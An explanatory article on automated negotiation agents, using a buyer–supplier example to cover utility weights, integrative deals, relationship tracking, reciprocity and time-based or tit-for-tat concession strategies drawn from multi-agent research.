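# Collaborative and competitive strategies in automated negotiation: choosing the next offer with the relationship in mind

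## What an offer does for the deal and for the relationship

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science concerned with programs, called agents, that bargain. Each agent acts for a person, a company or another program, and two agents negotiate when both could gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. They may bargain over the price of a shipment, the time of a meeting, or which machine takes on a job. *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (De Jonge, 2025), an open textbook that still gains a chapter every few months, covers the game theory of negotiation, how to model opponents, and how to evaluate negotiation algorithms.

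An offer proposes a deal, but it also influences what the recipient thinks of the sender. That opinion may affect how well the two sides work together afterwards, or whether they deal with each other again at all. The effect on the deal is simpler to quantify, and a designer can easily leave out the effect on the relationship.

### Offers, deadlines and walking away

Before two agents can bargain, they need a protocol, a shared set of rules for who may do what and when. The usual choice is the alternating-offers protocol, which *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) credits to Rubinstein's 1982 work and adopts because it is simple and widely used. One agent proposes a complete deal, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer. They take turns until one accepts or the deadline arrives. Within these rules, each agent's strategy determines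 what it proposes.

A small example will serve from here on. A buyer and a supplier have to settle a price *p* and a delivery time *d*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At *p* = 0 the price is the lowest under discussion, and at *d* = 0 the delivery is the fastest. The buyer would like both numbers low and the supplier would like both high, but they do not care about the two issues equally:

Buyer's utility = 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3(1 − *d*)

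Supplier's utility = 0.3*p* + 0.7*d*

Utility measures how good an outcome is for one agent, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Both lines use a common formula, which *Learnable Strategies* calls a linear additive utility. It scores each issue separately, multiplies each score by a weight for that issue's importance, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. The formula assumes that the issues do not interact, so fast delivery is worth the same to the buyer at a high price as at a low one. This may not hold for real buyers, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

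The buyer opened with *p* = *d* = 0.2, a deal worth 0.80 to the buyer and 0.20 to the supplier. The supplier countered with *p* = *d* = 0.8, which is worth 0.20 to the buyer and 0.80 to the supplier. The buyer moves next.

An agent should refuse any offer worth less to it than its reservation value, the utility it gets without a deal. If another supplier offered terms worth 0.35 to the buyer, the buyer's reservation value would be 0.35, and the present request, at 0.20, would be worse than walking away. If the deadline passes without an agreement, each side gets its reservation value. In many models an agreement also loses value over time, so an agent that holds out loses some utility to the delay even when it wins better terms. Reservation values and weights are normally private. Although this example gives both formulas, the buyer sees only its own and has to work from a counterpart model,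 an estimate of what the other side wants and will accept.

### Dividing a gain and enlarging it

Negotiation researchers separate situations in which one side's gain is the other's loss from those in which the two can enlarge what there is to share. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), which set language models to bargain with each other, explains the difference with a pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, each slice that goes to Alice is a slice Bob does not get. The paper calls an issue of this kind distributive. Now let Alice be much the hungrier of the two, and let Bob love a thick crust while Alice only slightly prefers a thin one. Alice can take more slices, Bob can have the crust, and both come out ahead of an even split on every point. A negotiation with this property is integrative. It needs at least two issues, and the two sides must weigh them differently.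 (There are also compatible issues, on which both want the same thing and need only find that out.)

The buyer and the supplier are in an integrative negotiation, though their opening moves don't show it. When they raise or lower *p* and *d* together, they only transfer utility between them. Raising both by 0.1 lowers the buyer's utility by 0.10 and raises the supplier's by 0.10. Meeting halfway leaves each with 0.50. But delaying delivery by 0.1 alone lowers the buyer's utility by 0.03 and raises the supplier's by 0.07, while cutting the price by 0.1 lowers the supplier's utility by 0.03 and raises the buyer's by 0.07. If they do both, each gains 0.04. Starting from the halfway point, they can repeat this exchange until the price is at its lowest and the delivery at its slowest.

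| Deal | *p* | *d* | Buyer | Supplier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening offer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Supplier's request | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lowest price, slowest delivery | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

The last deal in the table is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other. The halfway deal is not efficient, since it gives each side 0.50 and the last deal gives each 0.70. But efficiency is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because every deal in this example with the lowest price or the slowest delivery is efficient, including *p* = *d* = 0, where the buyer gets 1 and the supplier gets nothing. Two agents that have found all the efficient deals still have to choose among them, which means deciding how to divide the value.

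They can also lose the gain by settling the issues one at a time. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) treats how the issues will be settled as a separate choice, called the negotiation procedure. If the buyer and the supplier compromise on a price of 0.5 before they discuss delivery, the buyer can no longer offer to accept slower delivery in return for a lower price. The paper compares three procedures, including the package deal, in which every offer covers all the issues. The package deal can take the most computation, but it is best for each party and is the only one of the three that yields Pareto-efficient outcomes. The buyer and the supplier negotiate in packages, so they can still reach the better deal if one of them proposes it.

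### Collaborative and competitive attitudes

Whether an agent looks for such a deal depends partly on what it counts as better. The standard way to describe this is the dual concern model from psychology, which rates a negotiator on two independent scales, concern for its own outcome and concern for the other side's. Zhang, Lesser and Wagner's *How Cooperative Should I Be?* applies the model to software agents and names four types of agent. A competitive agent attaches importance only to its own outcome, while a cooperative one (called collaborative here) gives both outcomes the same importance. An accommodative agent cares only about the other's outcome, and an avoidant one cares about neither, because the negotiation is not worth its time. Between competitive and collaborative lies a continuous range. An agent's attitude is its place on this range, which is the weight it gives the other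 side's outcome relative to its own.

The buyer's attitude changes how it ranks deals, not what each deal is worth to it. A purely competitive buyer prefers its opening offer, worth 0.80 to it, to the deal that gives both sides 0.70. A buyer that counts both utilities equally prefers the second deal, because the utilities add up to 1.40 rather than 1.00. The same buyer is indifferent between its own opening offer and the supplier's request, because both add up to 1.00. A collaborative attitude in this sense is therefore not the same as fairness, and a designer who wants even splits has to specify them separately.

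A competitive negotiator can still enlarge the gain. At *p* = 0 and *d* = 0.4, the buyer would get 0.88 and the supplier 0.28, both more than they would get from the buyer's opening offer. A selfish buyer with a good model of the supplier would find that deal and propose it.

*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that people who cared about both sides' outcomes were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes than egoistic negotiators, but not when their resistance to yielding was low. The example suggests why. A buyer that cares about the supplier and simply accepts its request adds nothing to the total. The buyer also has to be stubborn enough about its own share to keep searching until it finds *p* = 0 and *d* = 1. Other evidence for the model is more mixed. *A Test of the Motivations Underlying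 Choice of Conflict Strategies* (1999) examined people's motives for choosing a way to handle a conflict. The two concerns were significantly associated with dominating and obliging the other side, in regressions that accounted for up to 41% of the variance, but the model's predictions about how the concerns combine to produce other strategies were less well supported. This matters less to a programmer than to a psychologist, because an agent's concerns are parameters that somebody sets and don't have to be inferred as people's do.

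Those parameters need not be the same for everyone. Zhang and colleagues let an agent hold a different attitude towards each partner and each kind of request, so a colleague who wants help with a shared professional job may get a different answer when asking for a ride. Two agents' attitudes towards each other can also differ, so the buyer may be fully collaborative towards a supplier that is competitive towards it.

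### Wanting to keep the supplier

Whether an agent collaborates or competes is a separate choice from whether it cares about the relationship. Suppose a purely competitive buyer needs a delivery every month. It haggles the supplier down to 0.20, and the supplier signs but puts this buyer's orders at the back of the queue from then on. The formula 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3(1 − *d*) leaves out that loss because it covers only one deal. Even a competitive buyer has a reason to protect the relationship for its own gain.

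George Mason University's *How Negotiators Should Decide Whether to Play Nice or Rough* (2022) describes laboratory experiments by Einav Hart and Maurice Schweitzer that, unlike most negotiation studies, included what happens after the deal. In one experiment, participants played a boss negotiating a new sales employee's salary. The boss's payoff then depended on the employee's effort for some participants and on luck for others. Bosses whose payoff depended on effort rated the relationship as more important and bargained less aggressively, sometimes accepting a worse deal than they could have gotten. Their restraint made sense, because employees made much less effort for aggressive bosses. A general fondness for employees does not explain the difference between the two groups of bosses, since the groups differed in what determined their payoff.

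In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Schweitzer contrasted negotiating for a service with buying a used car, where the buyer never sees the seller again. Hard bargaining over the car may save a few hundred dollars without causing problems later. With a babysitter or a caterer, most of the value comes after the price is settled, and Schweitzer thinks it is sometimes better not to negotiate at all. Public ratings can make even a one-time deal affect later ones. A guest who rents a house through Airbnb may never meet the owner again, but the next owner can read the guest's rating. One side may also have more to gain from goodwill than the other. A customer wants the dry cleaner to take special care of a delicate coat, while the cleaner may have little to gain from the customer's goodwill once the price is fixed.

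All of this concerns people, who can resent a hard bargain and slack off. How much of it carries over to software depends on what the other side controls after the agreement. If a supplier's program can ship late, raise its next opening price or drop a customer, the buyer has much the same reason to bargain with care as an employer has with a human employee. That reason disappears if the contract specifies everything, someone enforces it, and the two sides will never deal with each other again, even indirectly through reputation.

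Agents can also be collaborative without having a relationship to look after. For example, two scheduling programs inside one company may give each other's outcomes full weight when they divide up a job, then store nothing about each other afterwards. Where there is a relationship, the designer must also choose between offers meant to improve it and offers meant only to disturb it as little as possible.

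### What a program can store as a relationship

"Relationship" is too vague a word for a program to act on, so an agent needs data that represent the state of the relationship (its relationship standing). Designers have defined this standing in quite different ways.

The simplest record of a relationship is a ledger of who gave what. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, an agent may take on a task to repay favours it owes or to store up favours for later. *The LOGIC negotiation model* (2007) uses a more elaborate record, based on intimacy (closeness) and balance (fairness). Even a simple ledger needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change which concession counts as larger. If the buyer raises its price offer by 0.1, it loses 0.07 and the supplier gains 0.03. If it instead accepts 0.1 more delay, it loses 0.03 and the supplier gains 0.07. The price concession is therefore larger when measured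 by the buyer's loss, but smaller when measured by the supplier's gain. Each agent can measure only its own side exactly, so even two honest programs could record the price concession differently, the buyer's as 0.07 given and the supplier's as 0.03 received.

Trust is a forecast of how likely the other side is to keep its word, and it is naturally paired with a forecast of whether the other side would deal again. A ledger of past help can inform both. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier mechanism by Sandip Sen in which an agent calculates its probability of helping another from the extra cost of helping and how much it owes for past help. But the ledger and the forecasts can differ, since a supplier may be even with a customer it doesn't want to deal with again.

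An offer can also affect how the other side feels, but only if a person is negotiating or has a program negotiating for them. Researchers measure these feelings afterwards by questionnaire and call them subjective value. During the bargaining, an agent can at best guess at them, and it needs more than *p* and *d* to do so. Schweitzer's list of tactics that strain a relationship includes a high opening, slow concessions, anger and deception. The first two are visible in the sequence of offers, but anger shows in the wording, and a deception may come to light only after the goods arrive.

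The buyer's next move could affect each of these measures differently. If it repeats *p* = *d* = 0.2, it concedes nothing and the ledger does not change, though a human supplier who expected some movement may be annoyed. If it moves to *p* = *d* = 0.3, it gives up 0.10 and the supplier gains 0.10, so in this case the two ledgers agree. The supplier may still not trust the buyer any more, because the buyer has not yet had a promise to keep.

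## Deciding how much weight to give the other side

A program needs its attitude as a number. The simplest method is to multiply the other side's utility by a weight, *k*, and add the result to the agent's own utility:

Value of a deal to the buyer = buyer's utility + *k* × supplier's utility

At *k* = 0 the buyer is purely competitive, and at *k* = 1 it counts both utilities equally. Different values of *k* can lead to the same offer. Lowering the price raises the buyer's utility more than it reduces the supplier's, so the buyer prefers the lowest price at any weight from 0 to 1. Moving from the fastest delivery to the slowest reduces the buyer's utility by 0.30 and raises the supplier's by 0.70, so the buyer prefers slow delivery once 0.70*k* exceeds 0.30, at about *k* = 0.43. Below that weight, its favourite deal is *p* = *d* = 0, which gives the supplier nothing. Above it, its favourite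 combines the lowest price with the slowest delivery and gives each side 0.70. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 1 therefore leaves the buyer's favourite deal unchanged, though it changes how the buyer ranks some of the others.

Adding the two utilities also makes sense only if they are in comparable units, and scaling each from 0 to 1 does not guarantee that. A contract may be worth a million to the supplier and a thousand to the buyer, but each side's best deal will still score 1. The designer has to decide what counts as an equal gain before *k* = 1 can mean equal concern.

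### How a request carries the other agent's gain

In *Integrative Negotiation In Complex Organizational Agent Systems*, Zhang, Lesser and Wagner built such a weight into agents that choose which tasks to take on. The agents collect motivational quantities, each of which measures progress towards one goal. A utility curve converts each quantity into utility, and another function combines these utilities into an overall utility. Every task takes time, has a deadline, produces some quantities and may use up others. A scheduler picks the set and order of tasks that give the agent the most utility.

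When agent A asks agent B to do a task, A can transfer two kinds of quantity to B. The goal-related quantity rewards B for the work. If B receives 3 units and its utility curve gives 2 utility per unit, B gains 6 utility. The relational quantity measures how much A gains. If the task is worth 20 to A, A transfers 20 units with the request, and B's curve for those units represents its attitude towards A. In the simplest case, this curve is a straight line with slope *k*. Zhang and colleagues call B self-interested when *k* is 0, half-cooperative at 0.5 and completely cooperative at 1. Above 1, B is accommodative and gives A's gain more weight than its own.

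The utility that B gets from the relational quantity is "virtual". It affects which task B chooses, but the researchers leave it out when they add up how well everyone did, because including it would count A's gain twice.

If B's attitude differs between partners or kinds of request, it uses a separate curve for each. B can change these curves over time, whereas the designer fixes the goal-related ones. A curve may also bend, so that B is fully collaborative for a while and then competitive. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an IBM agent that makes hard drives to explain why one weight for every partner would not work. The agent supplies another IBM agent that assembles PCs, an NEC agent that has become a regular customer, and a distribution centre that buys occasionally. The IBM assembler seems to deserve the highest weight, but IBM may sometimes earn more by selling the drives to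 the distribution centre. NEC's weight should depend on how much the partnership matters, and should change if the partnership ends. Even the distribution centre may deserve a weight above zero, because customers tend not to return to a seller who charges them as much as it can.

### A job that pays 3 against a job that pays 9

In their worked example, a computer maker asks a hardware supplier for parts. The job pays the supplier 3 and is worth 10 to the computer maker. Another customer offers 9 for a job that needs the same time slot. (A third job, worth 4, fits in afterwards whichever one the supplier picks.) The supplier helps the computer maker only if

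3 + 10*k* > 9

so *k* must exceed 0.6. A competitive supplier takes the rival job and ends up with 13 in all. A fully collaborative one ends up with 7, having given up 6 so that the computer maker could gain 10. A half-collaborative supplier values the request at 8 and turns it down, but would accept if the rival job paid 7.

In general, the supplier helps when *k* is greater than its own loss divided by the other side's gain. At *k* = 0.5, it helps only if the gain is more than twice the loss. The refusal in the example leaves the two agents' combined total 4 lower than if the supplier had helped, because the other side would have gained 10 and the supplier would have lost 6. The supplier accepts every request that raises the total, and no others, only if *k* = 1 and the reported gain is accurate.

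### Two suppliers and one order

In the experiment, the gain that the computer maker reported was often wrong. It received 20 for each computer it finished on time and paid 3 to the hardware supplier and 3 to a transport agent, which left it with 14. It reported a gain of 7 to each of them (more if the computer could be ready early). But it needed both to agree, and neither knew whether the other would. Both also received outside offers that paid between 2 and 10.

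Zhang and colleagues randomly generated 48 sets of tasks and ran each set under all nine pairings of attitudes. The table shows social welfare, the paper's term for the three agents' total utility.

| | Transport agent, *k* = 0 | Transport agent, *k* = 0.5 | Transport agent, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware supplier, *k* = 0 | 1649 | 1692 | 1686 |
| Hardware supplier, *k* = 0.5 | 1702 | 1886 | 1905 |
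| Hardware supplier, *k* = 1 | 1672 | 1967 | 2022 |

When both suppliers were fully collaborative, the total was 23% higher than when both were competitive. When only one was collaborative, the total barely rose, to 1672 or 1686, and neither increase was statistically significant at the study's 1% level. If a supplier gives up a well-paid job to help, it achieves nothing when the other supplier declines and the computer never ships.

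Only the computer maker gained from full collaboration. Its utility rose from 218 to 842, while the hardware supplier's fell from 575 to 415 and the transport agent's fell from 856 to 766. The payments stayed at 3, so the suppliers got nothing back for their help. A company that owns all three agents may not mind this, but two independent suppliers would need some form of repayment to keep collaborating.

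The benefit also depended on what the suppliers gave up. When outside offers paid between 11 and 19, full collaboration cut the total to 0.93 of the competitive level, and half collaboration cut it to 0.98. This is probably because a finished computer brings in 20 but may displace one outside job at each supplier, and those two jobs were together worth about 30 on average, compared with about 12 at the original rates. A fully collaborative supplier would normally value the request at 3 + 7 = 10 and choose any of the higher-paying outside offers instead. But the chance of finishing early can raise that value enough to beat a job that pays 11 or 12, and if the other supplier then declines, the first has given up that job for nothing.

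### Is half collaborative better than fully collaborative?

Zhang and colleagues argue that no agent can be fully collaborative in the strict sense, because it would have to know every other agent's utility and the state of every goal in the organisation. An agent without this knowledge may therefore serve the organisation best by being partly collaborative. They test this idea by averaging the hardware supplier's results over the transport agent's three possible attitudes, treating each as equally likely.

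| Hardware supplier's *k* | Its own utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 583 | 1679 |
| 0.5 | 487 | 1831 |
| 1 | 395 | 1887 |

Full collaboration still gave the highest total, so these figures do not support the claim that half collaboration is better for the organisation. Half collaboration did achieve most of the gain in the total, and the supplier lost 17% of its utility instead of 32%. Going from 0 to 0.5 raised the total by 152 and lowered the supplier's utility by 96, while going from 0.5 to 1 raised the total by only 56 and lowered the supplier's utility by another 92.

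However, the total already includes the supplier's loss. A designer who prefers *k* = 0.5 on these figures is counting that loss twice. This makes sense if the supplier belongs to a separate firm, but much less if one organisation owns everything. Moving from 0.5 to 1 gives the other two agents 148 and takes 92 from the supplier, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values the others' gains at more than 0.62 of the supplier's. For the move from 0 to 0.5, the threshold is 0.39. The right setting is therefore 0.5 for someone who gives the others half weight and 1 for someone who gives them full weight, even though the supplier doesn't know its partner's attitude.

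One reason may be that the computer maker's report already allows for uncertainty. The hardware supplier's agreement brings in the full 20 if the transport agent is certain to deliver, and nothing if it is certain to refuse. A fully collaborative supplier values the request at 10, which is right when the transport agent is equally likely to deliver or refuse. Lowering *k* to 0.5 discounts for the same uncertainty a second time.

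Against a competitive transport agent, half collaboration gave the highest total, but only slightly: 1702, compared with 1672 for full collaboration. Against a half-collaborative transport agent, full collaboration gave 1967 and half collaboration 1886. Half collaboration would therefore give the better total on average only if the hardware supplier expected a competitive partner at least about three times in four.

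The transport agent has even less reason to limit its collaboration. Its delivery job for the computer maker is shorter than the hardware job, so it can accept the request and still fit in most of its outside work. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues put its loss from full collaboration at 5% and concluded that it should always collaborate fully. The average loss over the nine pairings is about 8%, still far less than the hardware supplier's 32%.

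### When the reported gain may be a lie

All of this assumes that agents do not lie about how important a task is, as Zhang and colleagues state in a footnote. But an agent could gain by lying. In the example with the job that pays 3, the half-collaborative supplier turned down a request worth 10 to the computer maker, but it would have accepted if the computer maker had claimed 13. If the real gain was 10, accepting would still have raised the total by 4, but the supplier would have lost 6. If the real gain was only 4, accepting would have lowered the total by 2.

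A more collaborative agent is easier to fool. At *k* = 1 the supplier accepts any claim above 6, and at *k* = 0 it ignores claims. A high weight is therefore safest when one organisation can check both programs' reports, and riskiest when the other side is unknown.

One way to discourage agents from exaggerating their needs is to make them pay for it. Frank Grove, Oly Mistry and Sandip Sen designed such a scheme, published in *ACAN2009*, a workshop volume edited by Ito, Zhang and colleagues (2009). Two agents want the same resource, and each reports how urgently it needs it on a scale up to 1. The agent with the higher report wins and pays the loser's report multiplied by the loser's distrust of the winner, which ranges from 0 to 1. The winner therefore pays nothing if the loser trusts it completely, and pays the loser's full report if the loser distrusts it completely, as in a Vickrey auction,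 where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

The researchers tested the scheme against "bullies" that always reported 1, even when this was false. Agents that learned to distrust a bully made it pay so much that its total gain stayed near zero. Agents that also raised their own reports against it made it lose steadily. Groups of only learning agents came to trust each other, paid almost nothing, and did better than groups that always used the auction. But in a population of all the types, agents that trusted nobody did best on average. Bullies also did well when there were enough naive agents to exploit.

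### Brownie points for keeping a commitment

An agent can also do without reports of other agents' gains and give weight to its own record of loyalty. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, studied agents that belong to a team and receive tempting offers from outside. In their example, a systems administrator has promised to upgrade an operating system and is then invited to a Nobel laureate's lecture at the same hour. Each agent keeps a private count of "brownie points", which goes up when it stays with the team's task and down when it drops the task (defaults):

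Points after staying = current points + offer / task

Points after defaulting = current points − task² / offer

Here "task" and "offer" stand for what each pays. An agent with 100 points, a task worth 20 and an offer worth 40 would have 102 points if it stayed and 90 if it defaulted. An agent earns more points for turning down a more valuable offer and loses more for abandoning a more valuable task.

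Points and money have different units, so the agent divides each by the larger of its two possible values before weighing them. Defaulting in the example leaves the agent with 90/102, or about 88%, of the points it could have had. With a weight of 0.3 on points and 0.7 on income, the agent defaults only when staying would reduce its estimated income by more than about 5%, or about 12% if the weights are equal. Estimated income includes future pay, because the team gives less valuable tasks to agents that default often.

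Glass and Grosz simulated 12 agents over a year of weekly work, with 250 to 350 outside offers a week that paid better on average than the team's tasks. The more weight the agents gave to brownie points, the less often they defaulted and the more they earned from team tasks. But on the busiest schedule, their total income, including outside jobs, peaked at a weight of about 0.3, although nearby weights did about as well. Above that, agents turned down outside jobs that would have more than covered the team's losses. On lighter schedules, total income appeared to be highest when brownie points had no weight, and it varied little over a wide range of weights above zero.

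This looks like better evidence for partial collaboration than the computer-maker experiment, but brownie points measure something different from *k*. An agent at *k* = 1 would accept an outside job that brings in more than its team loses, because that raises the total, while an agent with a very high weight on brownie points would refuse the same job out of loyalty. The result is evidence against too much loyalty, but it leaves open how much weight an agent should give to its teammates' utility.

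Brownie points are also less specific than the relational quantity, since an agent keeps one count for the whole team and can't be more loyal to one colleague than to another. They don't stop a colleague from taking advantage either, because an agent that defaults keeps the outside pay while the whole team shares the cost. Glass and Grosz report that in mixed teams the less responsible agents did slightly better than the responsible ones, although a team of only irresponsible agents did worse than a team of responsible ones.

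### Helping those who have helped before

Sandip Sen's reciprocity rule deals with free riders by making help depend on each partner's record. Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, starts from a weakness of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating with whoever cooperated last time. Suppose A spends five minutes picking up B's photographs and then asks B for a drive to the airport that will take two hours. Tit-for-tat tells B to agree, because it does not compare the sizes of favours. Sen's agents do compare them, and they decide by chance, with these odds:

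Probability of helping = 1 / (1 + e^*x*), where *x* = (*C* − *β* × average cost − *B*) / *τ*

*C* is what the help would cost the helper. *B* is the total the helper has saved through this partner's help, minus the total cost of the help it has given in return. The designer chooses *β*, which sets how generous the agent is to strangers, and *τ*, which sets how gradually the odds change as the cost rises.

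In Sen's simulations, agents delivered packages from a depot and could carry one for another agent along the way. Delivering a package alone cost about 4 on average, and Sen set *β* to 0.5 and *τ* to 0.75. A stranger whose request would cost the helper 2 therefore has a 50% chance of getting help, and one whose request would cost 3 has a 21% chance. If the requester has already saved the helper 2, that 21% chance rises to 79%. If the helper has instead spent 2 on the requester and received nothing, it falls to about 2%.

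The helper uses only its own costs and savings, so the rule does not depend on the requester reporting its gain honestly. However, the helper cannot tell an urgent request from a trivial one that costs the same. Sen avoids this problem by letting agents ask only when the help would save the requester more than it costs the helper. Without that restriction, agents could swap favours that leave both of them worse off.

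Groups of reciprocating agents did almost as well as groups in which everybody always helped, and travelled about a third less than agents working alone. Selfish agents, which asked for help but never gave it, did better than reciprocating agents when there were few deliveries to make. They could get help from each reciprocating agent before it learned to refuse, and the reciprocating agents had too little time to make up the loss by helping one another.

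Generosity towards strangers has a similar drawback. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, compared cautious reciprocating agents (*β* = 0.5) with generous ones (*β* = 2). The cautious agents did better than selfish agents until the selfish made up about 80% of the population. The generous agents did worse than selfish agents in every mixture tested. But when only 10% of the population was selfish, both selfish and reciprocating agents did better under the generous setting than under the cautious one, because the reciprocating agents built useful partnerships faster.

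Sen then let the agents ask each other about a requester's record, which exposed selfish agents sooner but brought back the problem of honesty. Selfish agents that colluded to speak badly of helpful agents and praise one another overwhelmed the reciprocating agents once they made up more than 20% of the population. At worst, the reciprocating agents did about 75% more work than if they had never helped anyone. Sen then had the agents believe only those with a record of giving more help than they had received. This worked against the liars, but it assumes that helpful agents are truthful. A helpful agent may also have a reason to lie, since a partner with a bad reputation gets fewer requests from others and has more time to help it.

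### Learning the weight

Sen's balance is in effect a weight that the agent learns separately for each partner. The agent becomes more willing to help partners that have helped it, without being told who they are. It does not learn *k*, which is how much the other side's gain should count. A partner that returns every favour may still ask for help that brings that partner little benefit.

In their work on motivational quantities, Zhang and colleagues did not specify how an agent should choose its attitude. They suggested only that it consider who the other agent is, how their goals relate and what it has learned from experience. The journal version by Zhang, Lesser and Wagner (2006), *Integrative negotiation among agents situated in organizations*, describes agents that select their attitude dynamically. For the brownie-point agents, Glass and Grosz refer to a follow-up by Das, Grosz and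 Pfeffer, *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation*, in which agents learn to adjust their decisions to the community they work in.

Learning of this kind takes many encounters. Sen found that when half the agents were selfish, the basic reciprocity rule needed about 500 tasks per agent before it beat selfishness. The version that relied on trusted opinions needed about 100, even against agents that colluded to lie. A buyer that orders from a supplier once a month would need more than eight years to reach 100, so its designer will probably have to choose the initial weight by judgement and limit how much the buyer can lose if that judgement is wrong.

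## Deciding how much to concede

An agent's attitude determines which deals it prefers, but not how quickly it should concede. A competitive buyer whose production line stops tomorrow may concede faster than a collaborative one with months to spare. Designers therefore give an agent a separate rule that sets how much utility it asks for in its next offer. The rule may depend on the time left, the other side's latest move, or both.

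### Conceding as the deadline approaches

Many agents still use rules that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings set out in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* in 1998. Their example was British Telecom's process for quoting a customer for a new network. Departments inside the company mostly negotiated cooperatively, while the outside firms that checked customers' credit acted in their own interest. The agents sometimes had firm deadlines, mainly when several services had to be coordinated.

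The most an agent asks for and the least it will take (its reservation value) mark the ends of a range. A formula gives the share of that range it has conceded by time *t*:

Share conceded = *κ* + (1 − *κ*) × (*t* / *T*)^(1/*β*)

Here *T* is the deadline, *κ* is the share of the range the agent concedes in its opening offer, and *β* controls how fast it concedes after that. At the deadline the share is always 1, so the agent offers its reservation value. If *κ* is zero, then halfway to the deadline an agent with *β* at 0.2 has conceded 0.5^5, or about 3% of the range, while an agent with *β* at 5 has conceded 0.5^0.2, or about 87%. Faratin and colleagues call an agent "Boulware" when *β* is well below 1 and a "conceder" when it is well above 1.

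The buyer in the running example opened at 0.80. If its reservation value is 0.35, it has a range of 0.45, and it would ask for these utilities:

| Time used | Boulware (*β* = 0.2) | Steady (*β* = 1) | Conceder (*β* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The Boulware buyer makes about 41% of its total concession in the last tenth of the time. Faratin and colleagues note that a real Boulware negotiator also has a narrow range, so even its last offer is close to its first. Without a narrow range, the agent concedes late but can still concede a lot.

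The agent uses the same target to decide which offers to accept. It accepts any offer worth more to it than the counteroffer it was about to send. Halfway to the deadline, a conceder would therefore accept the even split worth 0.50, and the other two would refuse it.

Faratin and colleagues apply the formula to each issue separately. A buyer that used the same settings for price and delivery would raise *p* and *d* together and never reach the deal that gives both sides 0.70. In *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*, Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016) instead apply the formula to the utility of the whole offer. The agent can then choose among all the offers that meet its target, including ones the other side would prefer.

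Another version uses *N*, the number of counterparts the agent is negotiating with, instead of time. The share conceded becomes *κ* + (1 − *κ*)e^(−*N*). If *κ* is zero, a buyer talking to one supplier concedes 37% of its range, and a buyer talking to three concedes 5%, because it has less need to agree with any one of them.

### Conceding with a fallback

These curves don't account for how likely the other side is to accept each offer. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) starts from those probabilities. In its example, Bo wants to have dinner with Ace and has time to propose only one restaurant.

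| Proposal | Worth to Bo | Chance Ace accepts | Expected utility with no fallback | Expected utility with a fallback worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If a refusal leaves Bo with nothing, Bo should propose fast food, the safer choice. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi becomes the best proposal, although Ace will probably turn it down.

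Florijn and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a list of proposals for a negotiation with several rounds. At each step it adds the proposal that raises expected utility most, keeping the list ordered from best to worst for the proposing agent. With two rounds, Bo should open with sushi whether or not there is a meal in the freezer. If sushi is refused, Bo should offer Italian if there is a meal and fast food if there is no meal, because a better fallback makes the concession smaller.

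Florijn and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best sequence if the chances are right and do not change during the negotiation. In practice they may well change, because a supplier that has just received a concession may be more willing to make one itself.

### Answering a concession with a concession

Faratin and colleagues' tit-for-tat rules base the next offer on the other side's recent moves. They suggest these rules for agents that are under little pressure to agree and want protection against exploitation. Suppose the supplier cuts its price from 0.80 to 0.72 when the buyer's last offer was 0.20. Under relative tit-for-tat, the buyer copies the proportional change, multiplying its own price by 0.80/0.72 to get about 0.22. Under absolute tit-for-tat, it raises its offer by the same amount, 0.08, to 0.28. The absolute rule can also add or subtract a small random amount, which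 helps an agent that is stuck.

Averaged tit-for-tat is meant to copy the average percentage change over several recent offers, but its formula compares the first and last offers in that window, so it copies the total change. A buyer that looks back over two price cuts and replies after each one would answer most cuts twice. A designer who wants the average has to scale the reply down.

Under absolute matching, each side answers a concession with one of equal size, so their total concessions never differ by more than the latest one. Neither side can pull the other far from its opening offer without moving just as far itself. The relative rule does not guarantee this. In the example, the supplier gave up 0.08 on the price and got 0.02 back, because similar percentages of 0.80 and 0.20 are very different amounts.

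An agent can also take a weighted average of the prices that different rules give. If a time-based rule gives 0.24 and absolute tit-for-tat gives 0.28, a buyer that weights the time-based rule three times as heavily offers 0.25. The buyer can change the weights during the negotiation, for instance relying mostly on tit-for-tat early on and on the time-based rule near the deadline.

### How matching goes wrong

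Equal concessions lead to an even result only if both openings were equally ambitious. The buyer and the supplier opened equally far from the middle, so equal steps lead to the halfway deal. If the supplier had opened at *p* = *d* = 1, equal steps would have led to a deal at 0.6. The buyer would have got 0.40 and the supplier 0.60, although each had given up 0.40.

Two matchers can also stall. If each copies the other's last change and neither has moved, they will repeat their offers until the deadline, even when many deals would suit both. To avoid this, one of them has to concede first.

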